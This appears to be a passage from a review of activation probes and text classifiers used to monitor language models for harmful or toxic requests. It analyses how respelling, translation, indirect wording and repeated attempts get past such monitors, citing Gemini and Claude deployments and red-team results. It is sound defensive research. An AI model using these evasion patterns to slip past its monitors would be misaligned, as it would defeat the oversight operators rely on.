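The text classifiers' accuracy fell almost to chance, while the probes kept a substantial part of theirs. The probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. They had therefore learned something about harm beyond vocabulary, but much of their original performance depended on differences in topic or form.

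At the thresholds set on ordinary data, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 1.2% of the safe questions in XSTest. This suggests that they responded more to dangerous subjects than to isolated alarming words. In work by He and colleagues, probes similarly flagged harmless questions about a video game in which players spread a disease.

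The XSTest result differs sharply from the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues probed the last token in the last layer, while Schwarz took the maximum of each number in the activation over all tokens, at a layer chosen for each model. The two studies also used different training sets and thresholds, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Many probes may rely on trigger words, but not all do.

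Training on matched pairs largely solved the problem in the three models where Schwarz tried it. Probes trained this way had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs not used in training. However, a classifier that used only words reached 0.955 after the same training, so the pairs must have contained words that predicted the label, perhaps the verbs that name the requested action. The probes might have learned to recognise either harm or these words. Testing them on respelled versions of the same pairs would help to show which.

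Refusal can also depend on irrelevant words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (*Which Words a Model Fears*, 2026) studied eight models and found that harm-related words shifted activations along a direction that affects refusal, even when those words had no role in the request.

### Removing the words and keeping the harm

The other half of the test is implicit hate speech, such as a demeaning comparison in polite language. To study it, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, trained two small models, BERT-base and OPT-125M, to detect hate speech. They then averaged the models' activations separately for hateful and harmless texts, and classified each new text by which average its activations were closer to.

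A BERT model trained on mostly explicit hate scored 77 out of 100 on similar texts. It scored 61 on a collection of implicit hate, even though the researchers had computed the averages from labelled examples in that collection. A model trained on the implicit hate scored 74. Learning to recognise explicit hate therefore helped only partly with implicit hate. Models trained on other datasets did worst on incitement, classifying only 40% to 58% of examples correctly. Many of these examples were calls to action in neutral or even positive language.

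Implicit hate also took more layers to classify. Proskurina and colleagues let a 12-layer OPT model stop at the first layer where the classification was clear enough. It often stopped early on explicit hate but usually continued to layers 9 to 12 on implicit hate. A feature in an early layer may therefore be more likely to depend on openly abusive words. These models were specially trained to detect hate speech, so the results may not apply to features in a general language model.

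The model's original training data also matters. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo, one on filtered web text and one with posts from the forum 4chan added. They then fitted probes to each attention head using ToxiGen, a dataset designed for implicit hate. The probes' average accuracy was about one point higher in the version trained with 4chan posts, and more of that version's heads separated toxic from harmless text well. If a model represents implicit toxicity poorly, even a good search may find only features for explicit toxicity.

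### What would each kind of detector do?

No published study appears to have run both parts of the complementary test and a respelling or translation test on the same SAE features for toxic language. The table shows the expected results for four idealised detectors, starting from a slangy insult aimed at immigrants. The topic detector fires on any text about immigration.

| Detector | The insult, respelled or translated | A formal report that quotes the insult | A polite sentence with the same contempt |
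|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire |
| Tone | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Topic | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Harm | Fires | Does not fire | Fires |

Every detector except the word detector passes the first test. The tone detector also passes the second test, but only because the report is formal. If a friend quoted the insult in a slangy message of support, the tone detector would fire but the harm detector would not. The topic detector classifies both harmful texts correctly and fails only on the quotation, so testing with implicit abuse alone would not reveal this failure.

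Real features are likely to be mixtures. A feature that responds to a list of insults in many languages and spellings would fire on the first two texts but not the third. One that responds to hostile slang about immigrants might behave like the tone detector in all three tests. Researchers should therefore report how often a feature fires on each kind of text instead of assigning it to a single category.

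### Does a feature have to be pure to be useful?

A monitor does not need a feature that responds only to harm. Probes like those of Kramár and colleagues add little compute because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, so an operator can run one on every message and send whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate check. A feature that responds to a message's topic may be good enough for the first check.

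Going by Schwarz's figures for Mistral 7B, the probe could select messages for a slower check, but it would block too many harmless ones if used alone. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are about computer security and 20 of those are harmful. Suppose the probe flags 98.6% of the security messages, harmful or harmless, as it did on the matched pairs, and 1.2% of everything else, as it did on XSTest. It would flag about 20 harmful messages, 966 harmless ones about security and 1,188 others. The slower check would then run on about 2,200 messages instead of 100,000. If the service blocked every flagged message instead, it would turn away nearly everyone with a legitimate question about security.

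An impure feature is also useful only while what it tracks correlates with harm. On a forum where almost everyone writes informally, q_toxic and q_clean are nearly equal, so the tone feature's gap shrinks towards zero. An operator who had tested the feature on a mixture of insults and encyclopedia discussions would have no warning of this.

It matters more that a feature tracks only harm when researchers use it to change a model's output. Turning down a feature that tracks tone could lower the toxicity score by making the model write more formally, but the output could still contain a politely worded threat.

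## What do the failures mean for a monitor that people try to evade?

Someone trying to evade a monitor can keep rewriting a message until a version gets through. The monitor's accuracy on the form of text it handles worst therefore matters more than its average accuracy, as long as the model can still understand that form. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, and Anthropic has tested one on live traffic to Claude. The main text of each company's paper gives no separate results for misspelled or translated messages.

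### The average and the worst case

Let R(t) be the share of harmful texts that a monitor catches after a surface transformation t, counting only texts the model still understands. Let p(t) be how often writers use that transformation. Leaving the text unchanged counts as one of the options. A standard test measures the average:

average detection = Σ p(t) · R(t)

An adversary chooses t, so past frequencies say little about what the monitor will face. The more relevant figure is

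worst-case detection = minimum of R(t), over every t with C(t) ≥ c

where C(t) is the share of texts the model understands after the change, and c is a cut-off such as 80%. Without the cut-off, the minimum could come from a code that the model can hardly ever read.

Suppose a monitor catches 97% of plain messages, 85% of misspelled ones and 60% of translated ones. If 95% of malicious messages are plain, 4% misspelled and 1% translated, average detection is 96%, but worst-case detection is 60%.

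Even the minimum detection rate can overstate a monitor's performance, because an adversary can choose a different transformation for each message. If three respellings each get a different 10% of messages past the monitor, the minimum is 90%, but someone who tries all three will succeed with 30% of messages. The minimum also covers only the transformations tested. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) used language models to search for a published probe's mistakes and found patterns its developers had not reported.

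Averages can also hide the harm a defence does. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, adding a neutral instruction after the user's message lowered a Llama probe's average AUROC across nine benchmarks by only 0.004, but on one of them the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

A model may understand a harmful request and still refuse it, so Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, counted the harmful requests that a model answered and a monitor missed. Karne wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 English requests, keeping the aim of each the same, and gave them to Gemma-4-31B. The table shows the results for a probe that learned how much weight to give each token, with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary messages. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

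| Wording | Requests flagged | Requests answered | Answered requests caught | Answered and missed, as a share of all 647 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 99% | 12 | 75% | 0.5% |
| Direct | 94% | 71 | 68% | 3.5% |
| Indirect | 45% | 340 | 22% | 41% |

The average of the last column is 15%, but an adversary would use the indirect wording, for which the figure is 41%. The probe's AUROC on indirect requests was still 0.92. Karne changed how openly the requests stated their aim, so the figures do not measure the effect of misspelling or translation.

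### A million messages

Suppose a service receives a million messages, 1,000 of them malicious, and its monitor flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table uses the detection rates that David and colleagues measured with and without typing errors.

| | 97.4% detection | 85.4% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages caught | 974 | 854 |
| Malicious messages missed | 26 | 146 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
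| Total alarms | 10,964 | 10,844 |

Missed messages increase more than fivefold, but the total number of alarms falls by only about 1%. An operator who watched only that total would probably not notice the extra misses. False alarms outnumber real ones by more than ten to one in both cases, so blocking every flagged message would mostly affect innocent users.

It can also be hard to keep the false positive rate at 1%. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, chose thresholds meant to flag 1% of safe responses, but one probe flagged 6.8% of new safe responses. They had set the thresholds using only 51 safe responses, too few to estimate a 1% rate reliably. At a rate of 6.8%, the monitor in this example would raise about 68,000 false alarms.

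Repeated attempts give an adversary more chances to get through, but they also set off more alarms. If each attempt had an independent 14.6% chance of getting through, at least one of five would succeed 55% of the time, compared with 12% at the lower miss rate. Those five attempts would set off more than four alarms on average, while five harmless messages would set off 0.05. Counting alarms per account could therefore reveal people even if some of their messages get through. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a person who finds one reliable disguise may set off no further alarms.

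### Three kinds of failure

A message that the monitor misses is often not dangerous if the model did not understand it, because the model can then do little to help. Partial understanding leaves some risk. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two methods to disguise requests and answers. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other.

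A stronger or retrained model may also understand text that the current one cannot. The probes in He and colleagues' cipher experiment began to work once the model had learned the code, but a separate text filter would not improve just because the protected model had. Operators therefore need to repeat the comprehension check and the detection test whenever they change the model. The low risk does not apply to toxic messages between people, because the recipient may understand a disguised insult even if the model doesn't.

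If the model understood the text but the feature did not fire, the monitor has a real gap. The remedy depends on where the harm can still be detected. If another probe can find it in the same activation, the operator can retrain or replace the detector. If it is detectable only at later tokens, the monitor should read those. If no probe can find it in any activation, the operator probably needs a separate classifier.

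A feature can also fire on harmless text in a dialect, slang or a minority language, which harms ordinary users. The overall false positive rate may not reveal this. Suppose 2% of the harmless messages above are in a dialect, and the monitor flags 20% of those but only 0.61% of the rest. The overall rate is still about 1%, but 40% of the false alarms are for messages in the dialect.

Operators can find this problem by measuring false alarms separately for each group, and reduce it by adding harmless text from those groups to the training data. A higher threshold for the dialect would also reduce false alarms, but adversaries could then write in that dialect to avoid detection.

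False alarms can also increase after a model update. When Tsatsos moved probes to later versions of the same models, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, up from 29–42%.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The probe they selected passes each token's activation through a small neural network, takes a weighted average of the outputs over every run of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. This is a compromise between the mean and the maximum over all tokens.

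The training data included attacks, ordinary traffic, harmless security questions and conversations that became malicious over several turns. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and false alarms on harmless security questions less than half as heavily as missed attacks.

They then tested the probes on two kinds of altered attack that were not in the training data. The first used known jailbreaks, which change a prompt by fixed rules. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack in a less recognisable form.

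| Monitor | Ordinary prompts flagged | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe averaging all tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 0.3% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe was much better than the simple one on known jailbreaks, but only slightly better on rewritten attacks. Testing only on known jailbreaks would have made it seem to catch nearly every attack. The known jailbreaks are the closest test to a surface transformation, but the combined figure does not show whether the probe did badly on a particular kind of jailbreak.

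The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower overall error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Anthropic's combined system

Anthropic's system is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier version, which used separate text classifiers for requests and answers. In tests, that version raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

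The newer system starts with a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It monitors the request and then the answer as the model writes it, so it may still detect a request that was hard to recognise in its original form. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual token could not trigger an alarm. In use, the probe keeps a running average.

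The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long test on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

Paid testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past it, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and none that worked on all eight. That is 0.005 successful attacks per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for Anthropic's older design. With only one success, the true rate is very uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval would include the older design's rate. But the testers were actively trying to defeat the whole system, so their results are more relevant to how it would fare against an adversary than accuracy on a fixed set of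 prompts is.

### Probes and text classifiers on the same task

Guan and colleagues compared how well probes and text classifiers detected harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, using the same responses from Qwen2.5-32B. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, and Qwen3Guard, a text classifier with about four billion parameters, had 0.996. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a probe that averaged scores over short runs of tokens, because the probe reused Qwen2.5-32B's activations.

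The lower-compute probe also performed well while the model was still writing, catching 91.3% of harmful responses and wrongly flagging 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. Guan and colleagues did not test the monitors against attackers who adapted to them.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* tests ways to make models refuse more often. Its "toxicity" category consists of requests involving harassment, hate and discrimination. Adding a direction found by a toxicity probe changed the share of these requests that three models helped with by at most 1.3 percentage points, while training the models with DPO reduced it by 7 to 10 points. The paper does not test a probe for detecting toxic language, so these results do not show how well a toxicity probe would detect insults.

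### What each defence assumes

| Defence | Works only if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling first | The corrector can distinguish disguised words from names, slang and dialect | Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano recovered most of Perspective API's lost scores |
| Translate first | The translator recognises the language and preserves the insult | Gallifant and colleagues found almost no benefit for toxic comments |
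| Train on transformed text | Developers anticipate the changes people will make | David and colleagues reduced the loss from typing errors from 12 points to 3.7 |
| Read later tokens | The model has recovered the meaning by then | David and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.6 points |
| Combine layers | Different layers contain different evidence of harm | Cunningham and colleagues stopped more jailbreaks with all layers than with fewer |
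| Add a text classifier | It can read the text and makes different mistakes from the probe | It helped in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, but hardly at all in Karne's |

An activation monitor saves computation by reusing activations from text that the model is already processing. Correcting or translating a message before checking it removes much of this advantage, because the new version requires another pass through a model. Correction can also create false alarms by turning an unfamiliar but harmless word into an offensive one.

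Training on transformed text works best when the harmless examples are changed in the same ways as the harmful ones. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98% of answered indirect requests, up from 24%. But it also began to flag 16% of indirectly worded harmless messages, because it had seen that style only in harmful examples. When Karne added harmless messages in the same three wordings, the model flagged only 1.1% of them and still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

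The same principle should apply to respelling and translation, although Karne tested neither and did not retrain a probe. A monitor trained on misspelled insults and correctly spelled harmless comments could learn to treat bad spelling as a sign of toxicity.

Choosing toxicity features separately for each language, as *Qwen-Scope* does, avoids the weak transfer from English to distant languages, but it doesn't protect against misspellings within a language.

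A monitor that reads later tokens depends less on guessing what people will write, but the benefit varies by model. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, the probe read the model after an added instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign. This raised AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks by 0.038 in Llama, 0.032 in Gemma and only 0.006 in Qwen, where the probe already did well. Similar instructions also helped most probes that read many tokens, so a monitor can combine an instruction with reading many tokens.

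Combining layers could help with misspellings because an early layer may represent only fragments of a word, while a late layer may represent the predicted answer instead of the word. Cunningham and colleagues tested their all-layer probe on jailbreaks in general, so they did not establish that it works for this reason.

### Do activation monitors have an advantage?

The best argument for reading activations is that a separate text classifier may fail to decode a message that the protected model can decode. A probe uses the protected model's own processing, so it can use whatever the model has decoded. The cipher results from He and colleagues support this, and Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against ciphers better than language models did.

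But a model can understand a request without representing it as very harmful. Karne measured how far Gemma's activations pointed in a direction associated with harm, in units of the normal variation among harmless messages. Requests that Gemma refused scored 3.1 to 4.9, depending on the wording, while those it answered scored 1.2 to 1.5. A monitor that uses this score will tend to miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

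The three activation monitors in Karne's main test caught 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Four text classifiers caught between 4% and 55%, and the one that caught 55% was a much larger model that applied a written safety policy. Access to activations therefore did not guarantee better detection than a text classifier.

This objection may be weaker for misspelling and encoding than for indirect wording. If the model recovers the original word from a disguised one, its activations may represent the openly harmful request. Indirect wording never states the harmful aim, so the model has no explicit request to recover. An activation monitor is more likely to have an advantage in recognizing disguised text than in determining whether a request is harmful.

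The evidence on combining the two kinds of monitor is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe and classifier stopped more jailbreaks. In Karne's test, raising an alarm when either of two monitors fired never beat the best single monitor at the same 1% false positive rate, and averaging two monitors' scores beat it for only one of 21 pairs.

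The systems differed in ways that could explain this. Anthropic trained both of its detectors for a narrow set of dangers, and both had access to the model's answer. Karne's monitors covered many kinds of harm and received only the request. An indirect request may lead to an explicit answer, and a disguised one to an answer in plain language. Monitoring answers could therefore catch some of what both kinds of detector miss in the request.
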